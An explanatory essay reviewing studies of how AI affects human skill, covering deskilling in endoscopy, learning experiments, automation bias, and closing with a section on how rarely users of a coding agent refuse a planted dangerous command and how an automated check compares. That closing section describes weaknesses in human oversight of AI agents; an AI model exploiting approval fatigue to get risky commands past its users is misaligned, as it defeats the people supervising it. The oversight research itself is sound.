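It isn't obvious which measure is better for patients. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, notes that doctors without AI found significantly more adenomas of 6 millimetres or larger and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer, although overall adenoma detection was maintained with or without AI. A detection rate that consists largely of tiny growths may be a poor measure of how well a doctor finds the dangerous ones.

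Pedersen and colleagues also emphasise that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. AI might therefore make doctors less attentive during the period when they use it, with the effect wearing off after they stop. That would be more a change of habit than a loss of skill, though it would still matter to patients examined without AI. The Japanese results count somewhat against this explanation, because those doctors also alternated between rooms with and without AI, and their unassisted detection didn't decline.

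The Norwegian doctors may also have paid too little attention to the AI to become dependent on it. The AI did not improve the experienced group's detection, and some of the 13 endoscopists found its sound alerts disturbing.

Finally, the mix of patients changed in both studies. Among patients seen by the experienced Norwegian doctors, the share examined because of symptoms rose from 61 to 68 per cent between the first and last phases. The share returning for surveillance after an earlier polyp or cancer fell from 11 to 8 per cent. Surveillance patients are about twice as likely to have a polyp of the relevant size, so the change in mix would have lowered detection slightly even if the doctors' skill hadn't changed. In Poland, the suspension of screening may have changed the mix more, in ways that are harder to correct for.

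Yuichi Mori, a physician-researcher at the University of Oslo who worked on both studies, said in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* that more research was needed to confirm the effect. Doctors who use AI only on some days could plausibly have a small, temporary drop in attention. There is no good evidence yet that experienced endoscopists lose their skill for long.

### Forgetting after years of automation

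A 2018 study of accountants provides a clearer case of lost skill. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information systems researcher at Helsinki's Hanken School of Economics, and colleagues studied a group of accountants who had used an automated accounting system continuously for more than a decade. The system did not use AI. When it was taken away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Scientific American.

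The accountants' case fits the definition of deskilling better than the Polish result does, because the accountants no longer knew what to do and could not have fixed that by trying harder. They had also gone years without practice, while the Polish doctors still did almost half of their diagnostic colonoscopies unaided. But a single group of accountants can't show how common such forgetting is or how quickly it happens. It is also unclear how much people would forget if they used AI for only part of a task.

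Evidence of this kind remains scarce elsewhere. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed research on AI in medical diagnosis and appraised nine main studies, several on mammography. Only the Polish study measured what doctors could do without AI after a period of using it, and Sánchez grades such before-and-after comparisons as a "signal" at most. Sánchez worked alone in choosing the studies and left the Norwegian and Japanese ones out of the nine, so the review is not a complete inventory. Still, none of the nine tested the unassisted skill of radiologists or pathologists before and after they used AI.

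The randomised software experiment that Scientific American discusses alongside the Polish study tested what engineers learned from a new task, not whether they lost skills they already had. Rinta-Kahila similarly worries that the next generation in programming and law may lack hands-on experience of the basics. Both concerns are serious, but neither shows whether a lawyer who has drafted contracts for twenty years gets worse at it after handing the drafting to AI.

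### What professionals fear

Surveys show that many clinicians are concerned about losing skills. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) questioned 1,692 US physicians in January and February, and 88 per cent of those who answered the question were at least mildly concerned about skill loss. In Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, 77 per cent of doctors and 70 per cent of nurses were concerned about deskilling through over-reliance on AI. Wolters Kluwer sells a medical reference database that clinicians use to check AI answers, so it benefits from this concern. The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 355 clinicians for it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients* (2026).

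Neither survey tested anyone's skill. Much of the fear must be about the future, because only 17 per cent of the American Medical Association's respondents used AI to assist with diagnosis, far fewer than used it to summarise research or write up notes. Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, told the Newsweek event that Tanner covered, "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". People can feel uncomfortable without a familiar tool and still work well. Doctors could also be losing skill without feeling uncomfortable, since an endoscopist who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out.

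In the American Medical Association's survey, physicians with less than ten years in practice were more concerned about losing their skills, which they have had less time to build.

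## Learners who never acquire the skill

Doctors early in their careers may also worry about skills they haven't built yet. Some medical writers use the term "never-skilling" for when a learner never gains an ability because AI did the work that would have been the practice. The accountants who forgot routine tasks after years of automation had once known them, and people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. A trainee who has used the system since the first day would have to learn those tasks from scratch.

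A learner's unassisted test scores normally rise over time with or without AI, even if using AI has slowed their learning. Here too, researchers need a comparison group, in this case similar learners who practise without AI. If one class goes from 20 to 60 without AI while another goes from 20 to 45 with it, the shortfall is 15 points even though both classes improved. When researchers assign learners at random, the groups start out roughly equal, so comparing their final unassisted scores is enough.

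### How a supplied answer gets in the way

Psychologists distinguish performance during practice from learning, which is what a person can still do later and in new conditions. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, explains that one can improve without the other. Practice that feels harder often produces longer-lasting knowledge, because the learner has to recall information, notice mistakes and fix them. Psychologists call such obstacles desirable difficulties.

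Suppose a pupil has to work out 5/6 − 1/4. She might subtract the numerators and denominators separately and get 4/2, or 2. If she notices that the answer can't be larger than 5/6, she has a reason to look for her mistake. She then remembers that the denominators have to match, rewrites the problem as 10/12 − 3/12 and gets 7/12. A classmate who asks a chatbot gets the same answer immediately and hands it in without recalling the method or making a mistake he could learn from.

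Being stuck doesn't teach anything by itself. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which some received feedback telling them what to change and others received only prompts to reflect on their work. The odds that a student revised the work were about three times higher with direct feedback, because beginners often couldn't turn the reflective prompts into action. A pupil who has never heard of common denominators would learn more from a good explanation than from staring at 5/6 − 1/4 for an hour. If this account is right, AI should harm learning when it does the part the learner needs to practise, and help when it clears up something blocking that practice.

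### Experiments in which AI supplied the answers

In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school to practise mathematics with one of two AI tutors or with none (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). The experiment took four 90-minute sessions and covered about 15 per cent of the curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

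One tutor worked like ordinary ChatGPT. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports, in the abstract of an early version, that pupils with this tutor scored 48 per cent higher on practice problems than pupils without AI, but 17 per cent lower on a later exam taken without AI. The other tutor used the same model, GPT-4, but was instructed to give hints instead of solutions. It raised practice scores by 127 per cent, and Fan reports no detectable loss on the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought that both tutors taught mathematics very well.

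*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a similar test with adults who already had a related skill. The participants were 52 programmers who used the language Python every week but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

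The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as about 50 per cent with AI and 65 per cent without it. (The paper gives the gap as 17 per cent, though it is nearer 15.) By a rough calculation, the true gap could be between one and seven points. People with AI took about 23 minutes on average and those without it about 25, a difference that could easily be chance. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished.

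The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find what was wrong with a piece of code. Those without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which plausibly explains the larger gap, although Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison. A programmer at the online shop would also have needed debugging skill to reject the AI's bad fix for the delivery charge.

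The experiment doesn't prove that AI makes people slower and dumber, a conclusion that some readers drew and that Goedecke's *How does AI impact skill formation?* questions. The AI group wasn't slower, and a quiz on one library straight after the task can't measure general ability. Shen and Tamkin also told participants to finish as quickly as possible, which probably encouraged them to delegate to the AI, though many employers give the same instruction.

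The headline figure from the largest set of experiments on adults makes the result look more impressive than it is. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, either alone or with a GPT-5 assistant that already had every solution. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three test problems. The AI group solved 57 per cent of these, and the group that had worked alone solved 74 per cent. The AI group also skipped more of them (20 per cent against 11), although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

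Part of that gap probably came from how Liu and colleagues excluded people. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but an assistant that gives out answers makes it easy to solve three. This rule and an attention check removed 6 of the 191 people in the AI group and 43 of the 163 in the control group. The exclusions therefore removed many of the weakest members of the control group but not of the AI group.

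Liu and colleagues fixed this in Experiment 2 by giving everyone three easy problems beforehand and excluding people on the basis of those. They lost about 12 per cent of each group. The AI group solved 71 per cent of the test problems and the control group 77 per cent. This difference was statistically significant but only about a third the size of the original one. The AI group skipped 10 per cent of the problems and the control group 7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

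Experiment 3 used reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Participants first answered five questions with or without AI. On the next three, those who had used AI got 76 per cent right, compared with 89 per cent for the control group. They also skipped more questions (8 per cent against 1 per cent), counting answers given too fast for anyone to have read the text as skips.

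Much of this may not be failure to learn. Five reading questions can hardly teach an adult to read better, so the 13-point gap in experiment 3 more likely reflects effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone afterwards feels like more work. They tested people immediately after a 10-to-15-minute session and don't know whether the effect would last until the next day.

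There is some evidence of a longer-lasting effect. Fan cites a randomised trial by André Barcaui in which 120 students studied either with unrestricted use of a chatbot or by traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower.

The best-known study of this kind is much weaker evidence. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT used electrodes on the scalp (EEG) to record the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided. The ChatGPT group showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. Only 18 people returned for the final session, in which they switched conditions. People do less when ChatGPT is producing their essay, so the weaker connectivity is unsurprising, and it can't establish how well they will later write alone.

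### Learners who improved with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result from a careful experiment. They gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. Supervisors watched the room, which matters because in Shen and Tamkin's early online pilots at least a quarter of the people told not to use AI used it anyway.

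On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. The test had only five multiple-choice questions, so 6.7 points is about a third of a question per student. Only 68 per cent of those allowed to use AI did so, and if permission made no difference to the rest, the gain among users was about ten points. AI access also led to more cheating on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes think this explains at most a modest share of the gain.

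How the students spent their time may explain this. According to the study's records, students with AI spent 12 per cent less time on writing and 10 per cent more on reading and searching. AI therefore left them more time to learn about the topic, which was what the test measured. By contrast, Shen and Tamkin's assistant wrote the code that the quiz was about, and Liu's solved the same kind of fraction problem that came up in the test. The difference in time can't be the whole explanation, because the essays that these students wrote without AI a week later were also clearer and more relevant. Perhaps they wrote more clearly because they understood the topic better.

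Ready-made explanations from AI can also teach. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people working on algebra and statistics problems to get help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Those with ChatGPT's help learned significantly more than those with none, and their gains did not differ significantly from those of people with the tutors' help.

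In a trial at the University of Minnesota, about 100 law students did four legal tasks in sequence, some using Google's Gemini from the outset and others only for the final editing, according to the blog Midwest Frontier AI. Students who had used AI early did better later, even when they no longer had it, writes Daniel Schwarcz, one of the law professors who ran the trial, in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* The result surprised the professors. The students may have become better at legal reasoning, or may simply have started the later tasks with a clearer grasp of the case materials. Minnesota Law Magazine's *Research Insights* (2026) cautions that the tasks were more structured than much real legal work, and that the effects of sustained reliance are still unknown.

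#### Call centres and chess

Two studies of people with more practice also found gains. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) examined call-centre staff whose AI assistant suggested replies to customers. Staff resolved 15 per cent more problems on average with the assistant. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that during outages, staff who had used the assistant still handled chats faster without it than they had before it was introduced.

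The result from the outages is what one would expect if the staff had learned good replies from the suggestions. A call-centre worker may learn this way because she finds out within seconds how the customer takes a suggested reply, and she will probably meet the same complaint again that afternoon. But outages aren't a randomised experiment, people also get faster at a job by doing it, and speed is only one part of good service.

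Chess players have trained with computers for decades and compete without them. Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka (2023) found that this training raised players' Elo ratings by about 11 points a year, according to Yao. Elo ratings predict results from the gap between two players:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A player who gains an 11-point lead over a formerly equal opponent can expect to score 51.6 per cent against them instead of 50, and ten years of such gains would raise that to about 65 per cent. Lower-rated players gained the most, while players at world-champion level gained nothing. Yao points out that the computer replaces the opponent, so the player still has to choose every move. A pupil who gets a chatbot to do her fractions is more like a player who lets the computer choose the moves.

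### Asking for answers and asking for explanations

People with the same AI system often use it very differently. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of their AI group and sorted 24 people into six patterns of use:

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI delegation | Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive AI reliance | Asked a question or two, then delegated everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
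| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly had the AI find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Hybrid code-explanation | Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Generation then comprehension | Got code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people who sought some understanding averaged about 69 per cent, slightly above the group without AI, and the other 12 averaged about 33 per cent. Asking the AI conceptual questions was also nearly as fast as delegating the work to it.

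Participants were not assigned to these patterns, however, and for some patterns cause and effect could easily be reversed. The four people who kept asking the AI to fix their code took the longest and did worst on the quiz. Relying on the AI may have kept them from learning, or they may have relied on it because they were struggling. The 86 per cent figure comes from two people.

Experiment 2 by Liu and colleagues has larger groups but the same difficulty, because the people who asked the AI for answers were probably somewhat weaker at fractions, or less interested in them, to begin with. Of the people given AI, 61 per cent said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the test problems. The 27 per cent who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the control group's 77. The remaining 12 per cent, who said they hadn't used the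 AI at all, solved 89 per cent. Their 12-point lead over the control group can't be an effect of the AI, since both groups worked unaided. The likely reason is that people who are good at fractions, or who enjoy them, felt less need to ask. Scores on the three easy problems beforehand didn't differ significantly between the groups, but three problems are a crude measure of ability.

Random assignment still allows a rough check. The AI group scored six points lower than the control group. If asking for hints neither helped nor harmed, that entire loss fell on the 61 per cent who asked for answers, an average of about ten points each. They scored 12 points below the control group, so AI could have caused most of that difference.

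In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who used AI to explain concepts kept their gains in test scores, while those who had it draft their essays lost their advantage in essay quality once they no longer had AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. In both studies, people again chose for themselves whether or how to use AI.

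Fan reviews the research and finds three trials that randomised the kind of help people got, but none that randomised how people used it. The Turkish experiment comes closest to a fair test of answers against hints. However, Contractor and Reyes note that its hints were based on teachers' designs, so the hint tutor's better results may be partly due to the teachers' material as well as the withheld answers. Another of the three trials, with 968 people, had participants practise empathic communication while the AI only evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures.

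The contrast between asking for answers and asking for explanations is probably real, since it fits what psychologists knew about practice and appears repeatedly in very different tasks. But people who want answers may not learn as much as those in the bottom half of the table if an employer or teacher makes them ask for explanations. A person can read an explanation as passively as an answer, and can also learn a good deal by analyzing an answer.

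### Years of ordinary study

Hour-long experiments can't establish what happens to students who have had a chatbot for years. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of long-term effects in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with graphing problems, which require reading a plot and moving parts of it on the screen. If students were handing work to AI, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to the time they spent on graphing problems after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

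Over the next eleven quarters, relative study time fell by 26.9 per cent among college students, 31.3 per cent among high-school students and 9 per cent among middle-school students. It did not change detectably among ten- and eleven-year-olds. College placement tests provide a check, because some students take them under supervision and some at home. Time spent on word problems fell by 11.6 per cent in the unsupervised tests and not at all in the supervised ones.

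This is very good evidence that students use AI on word problems when unsupervised. The evidence that they learn less as a result is weaker, and comes from 6,698 answers to questions assigned at random in the supervised placement tests. Relative to graphing problems, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 per cent over the same eleven quarters. A fall of that size would reduce a student's chance of getting a word problem right from 60 per cent to about 53 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the fall in the odds runs from 2 to 44 per cent, so the true effect could be tiny or very large.

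In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 per cent. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use could explain a fall under supervision and a rise without it. But two separate causes could also produce that pattern. The records of test answers begin in mid-2020, during the pandemic. If later students arrived with weaker reading, they would do worse on word problems than on graphs when supervised, while cheating with AI at home would hide the weakness. The trends before ChatGPT show no such decline, though they cover only about two years. Rismanchian and colleagues acknowledge that they never observed AI use directly, and that the study times and test results come from different students, so they can't follow one person from using AI to failing a question. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

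#### Competitive programmers

Yao followed 10,419 people from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a website where programmers solve practice problems and compete for ratings. There was no record of who used AI, so Yao scored how much each person's practice looked AI-assisted. The signs were more problems solved on the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries after an error. After ChatGPT's release, people who scored one standard deviation higher gained about 18 fewer rating points, a difference equal to roughly 6 per cent of the average gain.

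Some of these programmers also competed in major international contests, where organisers ban AI and supervise everyone in person. Among them, Yao found no significant link between AI-like practice and slower progress on Codeforces. For those who had started in the AI era and reached the university contest, a bigger shift towards AI-like practice beforehand was associated with higher team scores, although the association was of borderline significance (p = 0.055). Yao interprets these results to mean that most people on the open site use AI in place of practice, while most of those who pass the AI-free qualifying rounds used it to practise better.

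That may be right, but each step depends on an indirect measure. Programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt when they improve or choose easier problems. The move towards AI-like practice didn't coincide closely with the release of either ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, an earlier AI coding tool. Codeforces contests are unsupervised, so some people may have used AI to raise the ratings that are supposed to measure their skill, which would hide part of any loss. The 6 per cent penalty is also small, much smaller than the experiments on beginners might suggest.

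### Junior lawyers after three months with AI

Junior professionals have more at stake in learning than school pupils or people doing fractions online, because their careers depend on it, and they learn mostly from work that AI can now do. David Autor, one of the economists behind the 2003 model of routine and nonroutine tasks, and six Google researchers studied 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the lawyers, chosen at random, got an AI tool for drafting patents, while the others went without it for three months.

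*AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that an AI tool raised the quality of lawyers' patent drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after ten days and 0.38 after ninety, as marked by attorneys who didn't know which lawyers had used it. Junior lawyers, those with less than seven years' experience, improved most. All the lawyers then reviewed and corrected a patent application without AI. According to the newsletter The Signal, those who had been using the tool did better by 0.32 standard deviations on average, but it was the senior lawyers who had the advantage, scoring 0.45 higher than seniors without the tool.

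The junior lawyers who had used AI showed no gain on average, but more of them did well and more did poorly than among juniors who had worked without it. According to Yao, Autor and the Google researchers think the tool sped up learning for some juniors and replaced learning for others. Autor told Lichtenberg that AI was "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer", because only lawyers who already understood the fundamentals improved their underlying skill.

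The result for juniors is based on very few people. *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a summary on a Korean programming forum, reports that 24 juniors did the unassisted review and that only seven of them had worked without AI. One or two unusual scores among those seven could greatly change the apparent spread. Autor (2025), in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, had registered the trial for up to 350 participants, but 133 enrolled and 42 of them didn't finish. The AI group also received training in using the tool well, which most junior lawyers may not get. Google, which made the tool, paid for the study.

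Juniors who used AI for three months reviewed the application about as well, on average, as juniors who didn't, and they produced better drafts in the meantime. A firm could reasonably be pleased with that. But it would have trouble telling which of the juniors using AI were learning, because the AI had improved their drafts whether or not they were. The difference appeared only when they had to find the faults in a document without help, which the firm will need them to do when they become responsible for checking the AI's work.

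## Complacency, automation bias and overreliance

A lawyer who knows how to find the faults in a patent application will still miss them if she assumes the software has dealt with them. People make mistakes like this while using AI, and can do so without having lost any skill. Psychologists have studied these mistakes since the early 1990s, at first mostly in aviation, under several names that are easy to confuse.

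Suppose a radiologist reads mammograms with software that marks suspicious areas. The software marks nothing on one scan, so she barely glances at the image, although she knows the software misses some cancers. This is automation complacency, or checking an automated system less closely than its error rate and the stakes warrant. She studies the next scan properly and sees a tumour, but the software rates the area harmless and she abandons her correct reading. This is automation bias, or following an automated suggestion over one's own evidence or judgement.

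Overreliance means accepting AI output more often than its accuracy justifies, and it can be detected only over many cases. If a radiologist accepts the software's answer on 98 of 100 scans and the software is right on only 90, she has accepted at least eight wrong answers. Accepting exactly 90 wouldn't prove that she had judged well, because she could have rejected ten correct answers and accepted all ten wrong ones.

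In practice, complacency and automation bias are hard to tell apart because they can lead to the same mistake. Someone who follows a wrong suggestion may never have looked at the other evidence, may have looked at it and discounted it, or may have looked at it without taking it in.

### Missed events and wrong commands

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine detected some malfunctions, and they had to catch the rest. The routine's detection rate stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

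After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine detected substantially fewer of its failures than people with the changing one. The constant group included people whose routine was consistently poor, so good performance by the machine can't fully explain the difference. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability. This suggests they could see the failures but missed them when they had other things to do. That is fairly reassuring about people whose only job is to monitor, although these people did so for only half an hour.

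*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer aid with people who had none. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong command on another six.

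| Events | Average handled correctly with the aid | Average without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong command | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(For the six unannounced events, any response counted. The "about 6" follows from subtraction.)

People with the aid obeyed about two-thirds of the wrong commands, even though an accurate gauge or map was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter obeyed all six, and one person obeyed none. Afterwards, people underestimated the aid on average, guessing that it had announced about 81 per cent of events and that 82 per cent of its commands were correct. The true figure for both was 94 per cent. Those who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility tended to obey more wrong commands (a correlation of 0.66).

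In the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, people with the aid did better than those without it over all 100 events, but worse on the 12 where the aid failed. The researchers' summary, that people without the aid outperformed those with it, is true of those 12 events but not of the full set. People with the aid got about 11 more events right when it worked and about six fewer when it failed. The aid would therefore have done more harm than good only if each event lost had mattered nearly twice as much as each event gained. An airline might weigh events that way, though a student in a psychology laboratory has no reason to.

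In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs, and the pairs obeyed just as many wrong commands and missed just as many unannounced events. The second member of each pair also had a sheet of multiplication problems to do, much as a real co-pilot has other duties. Telling people that they must verify every command made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" next to each one. People who had the two kinds of error explained to them beforehand obeyed 2.59 of the six wrong commands on average, compared with 3.84 for those given the usual instructions, but they missed no fewer unannounced events.

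Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. They found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and argued that the two overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. The finding about experts matters most here, because organisations often assume that someone with enough experience will catch the machine's mistakes.

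### Doctors and recruiters given bad advice

Experiments with radiologists support the conclusion about experts, with some qualification. Sánchez describes the best-known one, which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

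The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating on about 80 per cent of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. Experience helped a good deal, but wrong suggestions still misled many of the very experienced. The drops overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions, since correct suggestions probably raised the first figure above what the radiologists would have scored alone. Clinics would also be unlikely to keep using a real product that was wrong on 30 per cent of cases.

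A smaller study that Sánchez reviews did measure what readers could do alone. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. These skilled readers could find most of the cancers unaided but missed many of them when the software didn't flag them, much like the students with the unannounced events. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the study can't show how often this happens in ordinary screening.

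Advice from a language model may be harder to resist than a mark on an image because it comes in fluent, confident prose. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no direct test of it. The closest is a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. For one group, the researchers had planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the cases, and this group reasoned less accurately than the other. The course therefore didn't fully protect the physicians, but it may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained group to compare them with.

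Some of this overreliance has little to do with machines. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. Doctors who are unsure tend to take advice, which is often sensible.

People can also take too little of AI's advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92 per cent, so the physicians would probably have done better by following it more often. The trial didn't establish why they gained so little, but they may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression.

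Better AI can make the combined work of a person and an AI worse. In Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's experiment *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 job applications with the help of AI. Recruiters with the higher-quality AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with the lower-quality one. The AI in that experiment was far less capable than today's language models, but improving any system can make results worse if its users reduce their effort by enough to outweigh the improvement.

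### Cognitive surrender

Recent work with language models has added the term "cognitive surrender", which Shaw and Nave (2026) define in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* as adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberation. Psychologists often call intuition and deliberation System 1 and System 2, and Shaw and Nave propose AI as a System 3 that operates outside the brain. Someone who asks a chatbot for an answer and then tests it has offloaded some work but hasn't surrendered in this sense.

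Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The researchers secretly controlled whether the AI assistant gave correct or incorrect answers. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback did not remove the pattern.

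The 15-point loss is evidence of overreliance, because people got puzzles wrong that they would have solved alone. But it was reasonable for participants to trust the assistant. They had no reason to suspect that the experimenters had tampered with it, and ordinary experience would have taught them that chatbots are good at short puzzles. On these figures, using the assistant would lower the average score only if it were wrong more than five times in eight.

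It is also unclear what the third system adds to the explanation. The physicians who took bad advice from a supposed human expert behaved in much the same way, and people don't usually explain deference to a senior colleague as a separate system of thought. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where Shaw and Nave work, presents System 3 as influencing today's decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, but three experiments with puzzles can't establish that. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports what may be a more useful finding, that people with more trust in AI were more likely to surrender.

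*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, found a similar link with confidence. The workers gave 936 examples of how they used AI at work. They reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in themselves. When they did think critically, they described spending more of that effort on verifying and adapting the AI's output.

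The survey relies on people's own accounts of their thinking, and people aren't especially good at noticing when they have stopped paying attention. The link with confidence could also be harmless. Someone who asks an AI to reformat a table is right to be confident and has little to think critically about. Confidence would count as overreliance only if it exceeded the AI's accuracy on the task, which the survey didn't measure.

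### Approving a coding agent's requests

Coding agents provide better evidence of what people do at work, because the software records their decisions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are probably safe, so an attentive user would also approve nearly all of them, and the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some of what they are shown. It is also easier to form an opinion about a plan than about a command that follows dozens of others.

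Anthropic paid for a study of whether people notice a dangerous request. In it, 1,053 professional testers worked with the agent in a test environment, knowing that they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one harmless request on the screen with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

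People usually call this decline approval fatigue, because the more often someone has to approve something, the less attention they give each request. Some of the decline may have another cause, since testers who clicked through quickly would also have been more likely to reach a fiftieth request. Even the 17 per cent is very low, but the testers had no code of their own to lose, and someone with a real customer database might be more careful. I don't expect the gap to close completely, because so many ordinary requests surround the dangerous one.

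Anthropic ran the same 1,053 dangerous commands past an automated check, which blocked 937. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that it had let through. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0 per cent, with the check alone, to 89.6 per cent. The testers caught about 15 per cent of the commands that the check also caught, but only about 5 per cent of the 116 that it missed, where a human reviewer is most valuable.

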